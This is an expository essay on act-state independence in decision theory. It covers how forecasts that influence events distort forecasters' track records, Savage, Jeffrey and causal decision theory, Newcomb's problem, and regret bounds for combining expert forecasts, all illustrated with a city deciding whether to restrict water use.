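# Act-State Independence and the Choice Between Forecasters

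## Forecasters, acts and events

Act-state independence is a condition in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The condition holds when the probability of each relevant state of the world is the same whichever act a person takes. It holds for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one does not change the chance of rain. It fails for a government that builds houses because it expects house prices to rise, if the building lowers prices.

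Act-state independence matters particularly to people who depend on forecasters. They tend to judge forecasters by how their past forecasts turned out, and then act on the advice of whoever has done best. When people's own acts influence the events being forecast, a forecaster's record depends partly on those acts, and the forecaster with the best record may not be the one whose advice serves them best.

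### Two experts and a track record

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the standard formulation of this problem from the layperson's side. He describes a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field that she trusts enough to judge between them. He asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one more than the other, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past track records.

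The first four all have problems. A novice usually cannot tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true. Agreement among many experts adds little if they take their view from the same leader. Goldman uses a probability calculation to show that a follower who would echo the leader just as readily when the leader is wrong adds no evidence. Credentials rest on the agreement of the experts who award them. Evidence of bias is often easier to find, though both experts often have something to gain. Bias can matter a good deal, and Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies.

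Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can check them because a question that only an expert can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. One of his examples is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something the novice does not. Goldman's other example is a claim that treatment X will repair a broken machine or heal a sick body. The novice can see whether recovery comes faster with the treatment than without it.

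The two examples differ in a way that matters for act-state independence, although Goldman offers them as cases of the same thing. Nothing people do on hearing the astronomer will affect the eclipse. The repairer's claim concerns something people can change, but it specifies the act, since it is about what happens *if* someone applies the treatment. A plain forecast of a water shortage next summer differs from both, because people can change whether the shortage comes and the forecast doesn't specify what they will do.

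Goldman grants that his account "provides no algorithm" for settling disagreements between experts, and that a juror, for example, cannot look up the witnesses' track records. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, answers with a family of machine learning algorithms that average the experts' forecasts, giving more weight to those who have predicted well.

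Relying on experts' track records can cause problems even when everyone can see the records. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that laypeople seldom see more than a fraction of what an expert has believed, and often could not assess it if they did. Huang then removes both obstacles in a computer simulation. Simulated scientists try to work out how strongly a coin is biased. Each tosses it once per round, and everyone can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also partly adopt the opinions of those with the best records. The second community ends up less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settles too early on the views of a few members. The predictions do not affect the coin's bias, so act-state independence holds in this simulation. Any problems caused by forecasts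 changing events would come on top of those Huang found.

### Scoring a forecast

Here, a forecast is a probability for an event, such as 0.6 for a shortage this year. Keeping a track record requires a number for how badly each forecast turned out, which learning theorists call the loss. A common choice is squared loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

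A forecast of 0.6 for a shortage has a loss of (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, if the shortage occurs, and (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36, if it does not. A forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Because errors are squared, missing by 0.9 produces 81 times the loss of missing by 0.1. Huang uses one minus the squared error, so that higher is better, under the usual name of Brier score. Other losses are possible, and Herrmann illustrates his methods with the absolute difference between forecast and event. Under any of these measures, a forecaster's track record is the total or average over all rounds so far.

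Only two things enter the calculation, the forecast and what happened. What the people who heard the forecast did about it appears nowhere.

### Acts, states and expected utility

A chooser, meaning the person or body that hears the forecasts and then has to do something, needs more than a probability. Decision theorists set out the problem as a table. The rows are the acts open to the chooser. The columns are states, which Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes as conditions that are out of the chooser's control but matter for what to do. Each act and state together fix an outcome, which fills the cell where they meet. The chooser gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of the utilities in its row, with each state's probability as its weight:

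EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(A, S₁) + p(S₂) · u(A, S₂) + …

Expected-utility theory recommends the act for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking with an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, their ranking is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4.

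In both versions, the walker uses the same probability of rain for both rows of the table. Act-state independence permits this, and it does no harm in the umbrella case.

Herrmann prefers that a policy maker take only probabilities from forecasters and supply the utilities herself, rather than have forecasters recommend acts directly. Political groups who disagree about how good an outcome is can still agree on whether an event occurred, so they can agree on which forecasters did well. The arrangement also gives a dishonest expert less direct control over policy. Forecasts of frequent events can soon be checked, while it may take years to find out whether a decision was a good one. Herrmann adds that separating forecasts from decisions lets the policy maker ask how much her policies influence the events she wants to predict.

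### A city that may run short of water

Suppose a city must decide each year whether to restrict water use. The chance of a shortage is 0.6 without restriction and 0.1 with it. Restricting use causes a loss of 2, in units that combine money and inconvenience. A shortage adds a loss of 10 if the city has not restricted use and 4 if it has, because a city that already uses less water suffers less when supplies fail.

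| Act | Cost if there is a shortage | Cost if there is none | Actual chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 6 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Do not restrict | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |

A cost is a negative utility, so the act with the highest expected utility has the lowest expected cost. The city does not know the last column. It has two forecasters, who each give it one probability of a shortage every year. Forecaster A always gives 0.6 and forecaster B always gives 0.1.

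Suppose the city reasons as the walker did and applies one probability, p, to both acts. Restricting then seems to cost 2 + 4p, and not restricting seems to cost 10p. The two are equal when p is 1/3, so the city restricts whenever the forecast it trusts is above 1/3.

If the city trusts A, it uses a probability of 0.6 for both acts, calculates expected costs of 4.4 for restricting and 6 for not restricting, and restricts. If it trusts B, it uses 0.1 for both acts, calculates 2.4 and 1, and does not restrict. But the actual probability depends on the act. It is 0.1 if the city restricts, which gives an expected cost of 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4, and 0.6 if it does not, which gives 10 × 0.6 = 6. Restricting is therefore the better policy, and the city chooses it only if it trusts A.

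A's 0.6 is the true chance of a shortage in a year without restriction, and B's 0.1 is the true chance in a year with it. But the city restricts if it believes A and does not if it believes B, so whichever forecast it believes is wrong for that year.

This makes the track records misleading. If the city follows A for ten years, it should expect about one shortage. A, who gave 0.6 every year, will look like an alarmist, while B, whom nobody followed, will look very well informed. A council that goes by records will be tempted to switch to B. Once it does, it stops restricting, shortages come in about six years out of ten, and the expected yearly cost rises from 2.4 to 6. B's record was good, but it came entirely from years when the city restricted, and the city took B's advice as a reason to stop.

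The city's mistake is writing the same p in both rows, not getting the arithmetic wrong or trusting the wrong expert. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call this kind of error a "process mistake", which means treating a feature of the world as beyond one's influence when one's own actions can change it.

### Two ways for a forecast to change the event

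In the water example, the forecast affects the chance of a shortage only through the city's act. The city hears a forecast of 0.6 and restricts water use, which saves water. If A had shown the forecast only to the mayor and the city had still restricted use, the chance of a shortage would be the same.

King and Mertens illustrate this route with a well-known case from education. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment in which all the children in an elementary school took an intelligence test. The researchers told the teachers that the test could identify pupils about to "bloom", and named about a fifth of the children, whom they had chosen at random. Eight months later those children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others. The proposed explanation is that the teachers treated them differently, though later reviewers have warned against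 overstating the size of the effect. The forecast reached the pupils only through what their teachers did.

A forecast can also influence people other than the chooser. Suppose the newspaper prints A's 0.6. Some households take shorter showers, while others fill their bathtubs and garden tanks before the taps run dry. The first response lowers the chance of a shortage and the second raises it, even if the city does exactly what it would have done anyway. As King and Mertens record, the logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that publishing general observations about people's behaviour may change that behaviour. Some later writers treated publication as essential to any forecast that fulfils itself. King and Mertens reject that restriction because people can also use a forecast by acting on it privately.

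A forecast may affect the outcome by both routes at once. An epidemic forecast can move a government to close schools and can also frighten people into staying at home before the government decides anything. *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that the models used to forecast the course of COVID-19 could influence the outcomes they described, an effect that researchers studying economic models had already named performativity. The two routes call for different remedies. A city worried only about its own act could ask its forecasters for two numbers, one for a year with restriction and one for a year without it. If the newspaper's readers also respond, even those two numbers may shift once they are printed. The figures of 0.6 and 0.1 in the water example are based on the assumption that only the city's act, and not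 the readers' response, makes a difference.

Influence by either route can push the event towards the forecast or away from it. King and Mertens show that the direction can depend heavily on how people measure the event. Police software predicts a high crime rate in a district, and the department sends extra patrols. If the crime rate comes from arrests and police reports, it may well go up because more officers record more of the same behaviour, making the prediction self-fulfilling. If someone measures crime independently of the patrols, the same prediction may be self-defeating because the patrols drive offenders elsewhere. For the city, it is simplest to define a shortage as a reading on a reservoir gauge, which officials cannot change by deciding what to call a shortage.

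Many choices have none of these complications. Herrmann describes a coastal city that must divide its disaster budget between preparing for hurricanes and helping people with heatstroke. It needs probabilities for hurricanes and for heatwaves. Spending 80% rather than 60% of the money on heatstroke will not change the probability of a hurricane, and neither will anything residents do after reading the forecast. The city can therefore use one hurricane probability for every budget it considers, and a forecaster's record from years under one budget remains good evidence under another. The budget does change how much harm a hurricane does, so the city would lose this advantage if it asked forecasters for the probability of heavy hurricane damage instead.

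## Act-state independence in expected-utility theory

The expected-utility formula assigns each state a single probability, whatever the act, because of how Leonard Savage set up the theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defined an act as a function from states to consequences, which amounts to a list of what the chooser gets in each state. For the city, "do not restrict" is the list "a cost of 10 if there is a shortage, 0 if there is none".

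Savage did not take probabilities and utilities for granted. He started from a chooser's preferences among acts and laid down axioms for them, such as that someone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. He then proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if she had a probability p for the states and a utility u for each consequence, and preferred act f to act g exactly when

Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) · u(g(s)),

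where the sums run over all states s. The probabilities come from bets. If she would rather win a prize in the event of a shortage than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads, her probability for a shortage is above one half.

Savage's framework builds act-state independence into its definition of an act, before any of the axioms. Suppose the city can choose between two advertising campaigns that each cost 1, and only one of them persuades anybody to save water. Under either campaign the city pays 11 if there is a shortage and 1 if there is none. Savage defines an act by its consequence in each state, so the two campaigns are the same act, and the city cannot prefer the one that works. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, makes the general point that acts with identical consequences can differ in how probable they make the good ones, and that Savage's definition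 cannot represent this difference.

Bradley lists three conditions that a decision table must meet before Savage's theory applies. The act and the state together must settle the consequence. The states must be causally and probabilistically independent of the act. The value of a consequence must not depend on the state or the act that produced it. Health insurance can violate both the second condition, because insured people may take less care of their health, which economists call moral hazard, and the third, because money may be worth more to someone who is ill. In principle, the buyer could restore independence by defining the states as combinations of all the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link insurance to health, but Bradley notes that this can be very difficult.

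### Causal and probabilistic independence

A state is causally independent of an act if doing the act does not help bring the state about. It is probabilistically independent if learning that the chooser has done the act gives no evidence about the state, so that P(S | A), the probability of state S given act A, is the same for every act.

An act can be probabilistically independent of a state without being causally independent of it, and vice versa. Suppose a second city, upstream, measures the mountain snow each spring and restricts water use only after a dry winter. After a dry winter, the chance of a shortage is 0.6 without restriction and 0.3 with it. After a wet winter, it is 0.3 without restriction. The city will record shortages in about 30% of the years with restriction and 30% of the years without. Someone who hears only that the city has restricted use learns nothing about whether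 a shortage is coming, although restriction halves the chance in the years when the city imposes it. They do learn that the winter was dry, although restricting water use has no effect on snow.

It is not obvious whether Savage assumed causal or probabilistic independence, and Bradley reads him as requiring both. The usual descriptions of a state are causal. Bradley says that Savage's states are outside the agent's control, and Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, lists among the standard requirements that the decision maker's actions should not affect which state occurs. Savage's notation cannot express the probabilistic condition, because his p applies to sets of states and an act is not a set of states. "The probability of a shortage given restriction" therefore has no meaning in his system. It seems fairest to say that he assumed causal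 independence openly, and that using a single p commits him to probabilistic independence as well.

### When dominance fails

One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Choosing a dominant act looks safe because it seems to require no probabilities. Bradley points out that one of Savage's main axioms, the sure-thing principle, rests on the same idea. Under this principle, a preference between two acts must not depend on any state in which they have the same consequence.

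Suppose restricting water use no longer reduces the harm from a shortage, so the city loses 10 from a shortage under either act. It still loses 2 from restriction, and the chances of a shortage are still 0.1 and 0.6.

| Act | Cost if there is a shortage | Cost if there is none | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not restrict | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Not restricting costs 2 less in both states, so it dominates, but its expected cost is twice that of restricting. Dominance depends only on the costs within each state, whereas the city's choice also affects how likely each state is. The city will probably pay 2 if it restricts, and will more likely than not pay 10 if it does not.

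If the city uses one probability p for both acts here, restricting seems to cost 2 + 10p and not restricting seems to cost 10p. The city therefore declines to restrict whatever p is, and neither A, B nor any other forecaster can lead it to the better policy. In the original example, a city that trusted forecaster A at least ended up with the better policy.

### Jeffrey's conditional probabilities

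The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in the 1960s that lets the probability of a state vary with the act. Jeffrey's formula for the value of an act is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) · u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) · u(A, S₂) + …

For the city, this gives an expected cost of 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 for restricting and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for not restricting. If the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, P(S | A) equals P(S), and the formula uses the same probabilities for every act, as Savage's does.

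Jeffrey also stopped treating acts, states and consequences as separate kinds of thing. In his theory all three are propositions, and an act is a proposition that the chooser can make true at will. Bradley gives the example of rain, which is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman performing a rain dance.

| | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
|---|---|---|
| What the chooser ranks | Functions from states to consequences | Propositions |
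| What has a probability | Sets of states | Propositions, including those about her own acts |
| Probability of a state | The same under every act | Can differ between acts |
| Acts she must consider | Every function from states to consequences | Those she thinks she can carry out |
| Probabilities that fit her preferences | One set, if utilities do not vary with the state or act | Often more than one |

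The last row shows a drawback of Jeffrey's approach. Preferences in his framework do not determine a single probability function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* confirms.

A more serious worry is that P(S | A) treats the act as evidence about S, while the city wants to know what effect restriction will have. Suppose the upstream city also loses 2 from restriction and 10 from a shortage. If it takes its conditional probabilities from its records, it will use 0.3 for both acts and calculate expected losses of 5 for restricting and 3 for not restricting. After a dry winter the true expected losses are 5 and 6, so it should restrict. Jeffrey's defenders have a good reply. The city knows that the winter was dry and should condition on that too. It then compares a 0.3 probability of shortage if it restricts with 0.6 if it doesn't, although it can't get the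 0.6 from its records and will need another source, because it has always restricted water use after a dry winter.

### Newcomb's problem

The reply works because the upstream city can see what prompts it to act. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, describes a chooser who cannot. She faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose he is right about 90% of the people who make each choice.

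| Act | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With Jeffrey's formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So she should take only the opaque box.

Causal decision theorists disagree, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and her choice can't change that. If she assigns probability p to the million being there, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. On their view, the dominance argument, which failed for the city, is sound here because the states are causally independent of the act, though not probabilistically independent of it.

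Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal theorists answer that everyone who got the million could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes, and that the predictor was rewarding people for being disposed to choose badly. Lewis (1981) grants in *Causal decision theory* that the noncausal theory is simpler, but argues that Newcomb's problem and similar cases show that it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Philosophers still disagree, but the city can act without settling the dispute, because restricting water use both lowers the chance of a shortage and is evidence that the chance is lower.

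### Three causal formulas

Causal theorists need a replacement for P(S | A). Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, used the probability of a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the chooser did something:

U(A) = P(A □→ S₁) · u(A, S₁) + P(A □→ S₂) · u(A, S₂) + …

The formula A □→ S means "if the chooser did A, S would be the case". On the definition the philosopher Dorst explains, a state is causally independent of a choice between A and B if it would hold under A exactly when it would hold under B. The million in Newcomb's problem is independent of the choice in this sense, but the city's shortage is not.

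This formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow shows that without one, the formula can rate a terrible bet no worse than refusing it. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false and have a probability of zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero.

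David Lewis's version avoids this. He used what he called dependency hypotheses, which describe how the things the chooser cares about depend on what she does:

U(A) = P(K₁) · V(A and K₁) + P(K₂) · V(A and K₂) + …

A dependency hypothesis can assign chances to outcomes instead of specifying which outcome would occur. Suppose that under K₁ the chance of a shortage is 0.1 with restriction and 0.6 without. If the city is sure of K₁, Lewis's formula again gives expected costs of 3 with restriction and 6 without. Now suppose the city gives equal probability to K₁ and K₂, where K₂ is the hypothesis that restriction has no effect and the chance of a shortage is 0.6 either way. Restricting has an expected cost of 8 under K₂, so its overall expected cost is 5.5. Not restricting still has an expected cost of 6, so the city should restrict unless it is more than 60% confident in K₂.

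James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gave a still more general formula in 1999:

U(A) = P^A(W₁) · V(W₁) + P^A(W₂) · V(W₂) + …

Each W is a possible world, a complete way things might be, and P^A(W) is how likely W would be if the chooser did A. The chooser calculates P^A by imaging, which moves the probability of each world to the worlds that might have resulted from A. Jeffrey instead conditions on A, which eliminates every world in which she does not do A and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Joyce's formula can still be used when there is no fact even about what the chances would be.

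Gallow argues that these authors differ mainly in how much they assume is settled about what would happen, and proves that their formulas agree when enough is settled. Lewis had said much the same. Rabinowicz recalls in *Letters from Long Ago* that he thought Lewis was too ecumenical, and that Lewis accepted some of his criticisms and rejected others. For the city, all three formulas give 3 and 6.

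### Redefining the states

Another option is to keep Savage's formula but change the columns, so that each state describes what would happen under every act the chooser might take. Schipper traces the idea to Jeffrey, by way of Gibbard and Harper, and argues that any one-person decision under uncertainty can take this form. If restriction never causes a shortage, the city has three states to consider.

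| Act | Shortage either way (0.1) | Shortage only if unrestricted (0.5) | No shortage either way (0.4) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not restrict | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The city can now use the same probabilities in both rows, because restricting water use does not change whether a shortage would come without restrictions. Leaving water use unrestricted no longer dominates, since it costs 8 more in the middle column. Both forecasters were right, but about different sets of the new states. A's 0.6 is the probability of the first two columns together, and B's 0.1 is the probability of the first alone.

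The drawback is that the city never fully observes which state it was in. If it restricts and there is no shortage, it cannot tell whether restriction prevented one or was unnecessary. On the probabilities above, the chance that restriction prevented one is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If it restricts and a shortage comes anyway, it can conclude that the shortage would have come without restriction too, but only by assuming that restriction never causes one.

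Even unlimited data on both policies would not determine the probabilities in the table. The data would show that the chance of a shortage is 0.1 with restriction and 0.6 without. If restriction could sometimes cause a shortage (by leading people to hoard water, say), those figures are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.1 for a shortage either way. The expected costs depend only on the 0.1 and the 0.6, so the city can choose well without knowing the other probabilities.

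Redefining the states guarantees only that they are causally independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, the million would be in the box under both acts or under neither, so the new states are the same as the old ones, and the chooser's act is still evidence about which one obtains. Someone who accepts Jeffrey's view of the problem will not agree that redefining the states justifies giving each state the same probability under both acts.

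### Impossible acts

Savage's axioms cover preferences over every function from states to consequences, including functions that nobody could carry out. The economist Robert Aumann complained about this in a 1971 letter to Savage. One of his examples, which Schipper quotes, was an act that gives you sunshine if it rains and rain otherwise. Savage replied that such acts serve "something like construction lines in geometry", and that a person can say whether they would be attractive without being able to choose them. Bradley thinks Savage underestimated the problem. Applying the theory to life insurance would require the buyer to say how much she would like to be dead with the policy paid out, in states in which she is alive.

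Schipper shows the problem by redefining the states for someone who can own a firm or not, and who ends up with either $100 or nothing. Each of the four states specifies what owning and not owning would yield, so there are 16 functions from states to consequences. Only four of them assign every state a result that one of the two acts could produce there. Even getting $100 in every state is impossible, because in one state neither act yields $100.

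Schipper discusses three responses and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. One is to drop every state in which some consequence cannot occur. If the only consequences are a shortage and no shortage, this would remove the first and last of the city's three columns, which together have half the probability. Another is to drop the impossible acts, but then choices cannot reveal how likely the chooser thinks those states are. The third is to keep the impossible acts and ask people to rank them. Schipper notes that people sometimes sign contradictory contracts, though it is unclear what their choices among such contracts would mean.

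Savage's proof needs, for every consequence, an act that produces it in every state. In his example of a cook who has five good eggs and a sixth that may be rotten, one such act would make a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2015) prove in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that two of these constant acts are enough for any problem with finitely many acts, events and consequences. But even two are impossible on Schipper's states. Money prizes might provide them, but Gaifman and Liu warn that replacing all consequences with sums of money would make the theory much less appealing.

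These difficulties affect the use of preferences to *measure* a chooser's probabilities. They matter much less for the city, which has only two acts to compare, can carry out either one, and can get its probabilities from engineers.

### What choices reveal

Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D* that a chooser can obey Savage's axioms while believing that her acts affect the states, so an observer cannot rule out this belief by checking whether she obeys them. If only the probabilities vary with the act, her preferences will generally break the axioms. But utilities may vary with the act as well, and the two effects can cancel out. For example, a manager may be able to make high profits more likely only by working harder, which she dislikes.

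In Baccelli's example, an observer cannot tell from a chooser's valuations of two acts whether she thinks her acts influence the states. Across three states, act f pays 49, 25 and 1, and act g pays 2, 2 and 32. Suppose first that the states have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 under both acts, and that utility equals the payment. Then f is worth the same as a certain 25, and g the same as a certain 8. Now suppose instead that the probabilities under f are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and that utility under f is the square root of the payment. The expected utility of f is 5, so f is still worth a certain 25. If the probabilities under g are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and utility under g is the base-2 logarithm of the payment, then the expected utility of g is 3, and g is still worth a certain 8.

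Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see a violation of the axioms where there may be none. Schipper illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown mix. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to one on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". If the three colours are the only states, no set of probabilities fits both preferences. But someone who slightly distrusts the experimenter might allow for one extra ball on which only the bets on red and on "green or blue" would pay. With 30 balls of each colour and this extra one, the bets on red and green are worth about $34 and $33, and the bets on "green or blue" and "red or blue" about $67 and $66, so both preferences fit expected-utility theory.

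Baccelli's result is a problem for anyone who wants to define probabilities by choices alone. It matters less in practice, because there is other evidence about what people believe. An observer could ask the council whether it thinks restriction saves water. Baccelli also distinguishes his question of what an observer can infer from the question of how someone should choose from her own point of view. The council does not need to infer its own beliefs from its past decisions when it chooses.

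### Probabilities for one's own acts

The usual definition of P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A, so the city seems to need a probability for its own decision while it is still making it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should contain no such probabilities. They are hard to measure with bets. If a bookmaker offers the mayor good odds on restriction, she can take the bet and then restrict. Her willingness to bet shows what she is prepared to do for the money, and may show nothing about what she expected to do before the offer.

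The objection applies to the definition of probabilistic independence as well as to Jeffrey's formula, since both use P(S | A). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi criticised Jeffrey on similar grounds in 1991, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz both argued in 2002 that probabilities for one's own acts are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. The city can avoid taking sides by treating conditional probabilities as basic. An engineer who knows the reservoir can say that the chance of a shortage is 0.1 with restriction and 0.6 without, and have no opinion about what the council will do. Gibbard and Harper's formula does not require a probability for the act either, because it uses only the probabilities of counterfactuals.

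Spohn's objection also applies only to the person deliberating. A forecaster outside the council can assign a probability to restriction, and must do so to give a single probability for a shortage. If she thinks the council is 80% likely to restrict, and does not expect it to hear her forecast, she should forecast 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. That is the right forecast, even though the chance of a shortage is 0.1 if the council restricts and 0.6 if it does not.

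## The guarantee for combining forecasts

A city that can't tell which of its forecasters to trust can average their forecasts instead of choosing one, giving more weight each year to whoever has done better. Learning theorists call this prediction with expert advice, and have proved that the average does almost as well as the best forecaster in the group. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues) makes no assumptions about how the events come about. The theorem doesn't require act-state independence when the forecasts are averaged. The city can still go wrong by relying on it, because the theorem is about the accuracy of forecasts, and the city needs to know what would happen under each act.

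The standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), gives a simple case that shows how a guarantee without assumptions is possible. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each say yes or no every day, and one of them is never wrong, though nobody knows which. Each day the learner, meaning the person or rule that combines the forecasts, goes with the majority of those who have made no mistakes so far. Whenever that majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining forecasters drop out, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long this goes on. If no forecaster is perfect, dropping one after a single mistake is too harsh, so the learner can give that forecaster's vote less weight instead.

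### The protocol

There are N forecasters and T rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Every forecaster gives a probability for the event.
2. The learner sees all of these and gives a forecast of its own.
3. The event happens or does not.
4. The learner and every forecaster incur a loss, which depends on their own forecast and on what happened.

The learner's external regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single forecaster. If the learner's total loss is 23 and the best forecaster's is 20, the external regret is 3. The comparison uses the events that actually occurred. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe regret as the change in loss if the learner had followed the forecaster instead and "the environment did not change its action".

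### Exponential weights

The best-known rule is the exponentially weighted average. If forecaster i has a total loss of Lᵢ so far and now gives the forecast fᵢ, the learner forecasts

(e^(−ηL₁) · f₁ + e^(−ηL₂) · f₂ + …) / (e^(−ηL₁) + e^(−ηL₂) + …).

The learning rate η controls how quickly a forecaster's weight falls as her losses add up. The rule uses only the forecasters' losses, not the learner's own.

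In the water example, neither forecaster has any losses at the start, so A's 0.6 and B's 0.1 have equal weight and the learner forecasts 0.35. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.235, which suits a game of 100 years, the learner next forecasts 0.369 if there is a shortage in the first year and 0.340 if there is not.

### Proof of the bound

The theorem applies to convex losses between 0 and 1. A loss is convex if the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the forecasts' losses. Squared loss is convex. If there is a shortage in the first year, the learner's forecast of 0.35 has a loss of 0.4225, while A's loss of 0.16 and B's loss of 0.81 average 0.485.

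Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound by tracking the forecasters' total weight, W. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1, so W starts at N. L is the learner's total loss after T rounds, and L* is the best forecaster's.

The first step is to note that W can never be smaller than the best forecaster's own weight. After T rounds, therefore,

ln W ≥ −ηL*.

The second step limits how large W can be after each round. In any round, W is multiplied by the weighted average of e^(−η · loss) across the forecasters. An inequality proved by Wassily Hoeffding says that, for losses between 0 and 1, the logarithm of this average is at most

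−η · (weighted average loss) + η²/8.

Convexity provides the third step. The learner's loss is no more than the weighted average loss, so ln W changes in each round by at most −η · (learner's loss) + η²/8. Adding up all T rounds gives

ln W ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8.

Putting the two limits on ln W together and dividing by η gives the result:

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Each round in which the learner does badly shrinks the forecasters' total weight, which can't fall below the weight of the best forecaster. So the learner can do badly for long only if all the forecasters do.

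A higher learning rate reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N). With two forecasters and 100 rounds, η is about 0.235, each term is about 2.9, and the bound is about 5.9. With 1,000 forecasters over the same 100 rounds, the bound is only 18.6. With two forecasters over 10,000 rounds, it is 59, so the bound on regret per round falls from 0.059 to 0.0059.

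### How good the bound is

*Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw et al., 2020) reports that no method can guarantee much better than √((T/2) ln N) when the number of forecasters, N, and the number of rounds, T, are both large. With only two forecasters, the best possible guarantee is about √(T/(2π)), or 4.0 for 100 rounds.

The learner also has to know T in advance to set η this way. A learner that doesn't know T can lower the learning rate as the rounds go by. Chernov (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for this method in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*. Harvey and colleagues were the first to find the best possible guarantee for two forecasters, which is about 0.653√T.

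The city can do better than any of these because it uses squared loss, which is more sharply curved than convexity requires. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a bound of (ln N)/η for losses of this kind, with no term that grows with T. For squared loss, η can be as high as 1/2.

| Method | Bound on external regret | Two forecasters, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, T known | √((T/2) ln N) | 5.9 |
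| Best possible for two forecasters, T known | √(T/2π) | 4.0 |
| Exponential weights, T unknown | √(T ln N) | 8.3 |
| Best possible for two forecasters, T unknown | 0.653√T | 6.5 |
| Exponential weights with squared loss | 2 ln N | 1.4 |

Larger groups are harder to analyse exactly. Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that with six or more forecasters, no single pattern of gains based on the forecasters' current ranking is always the hardest for the learner.

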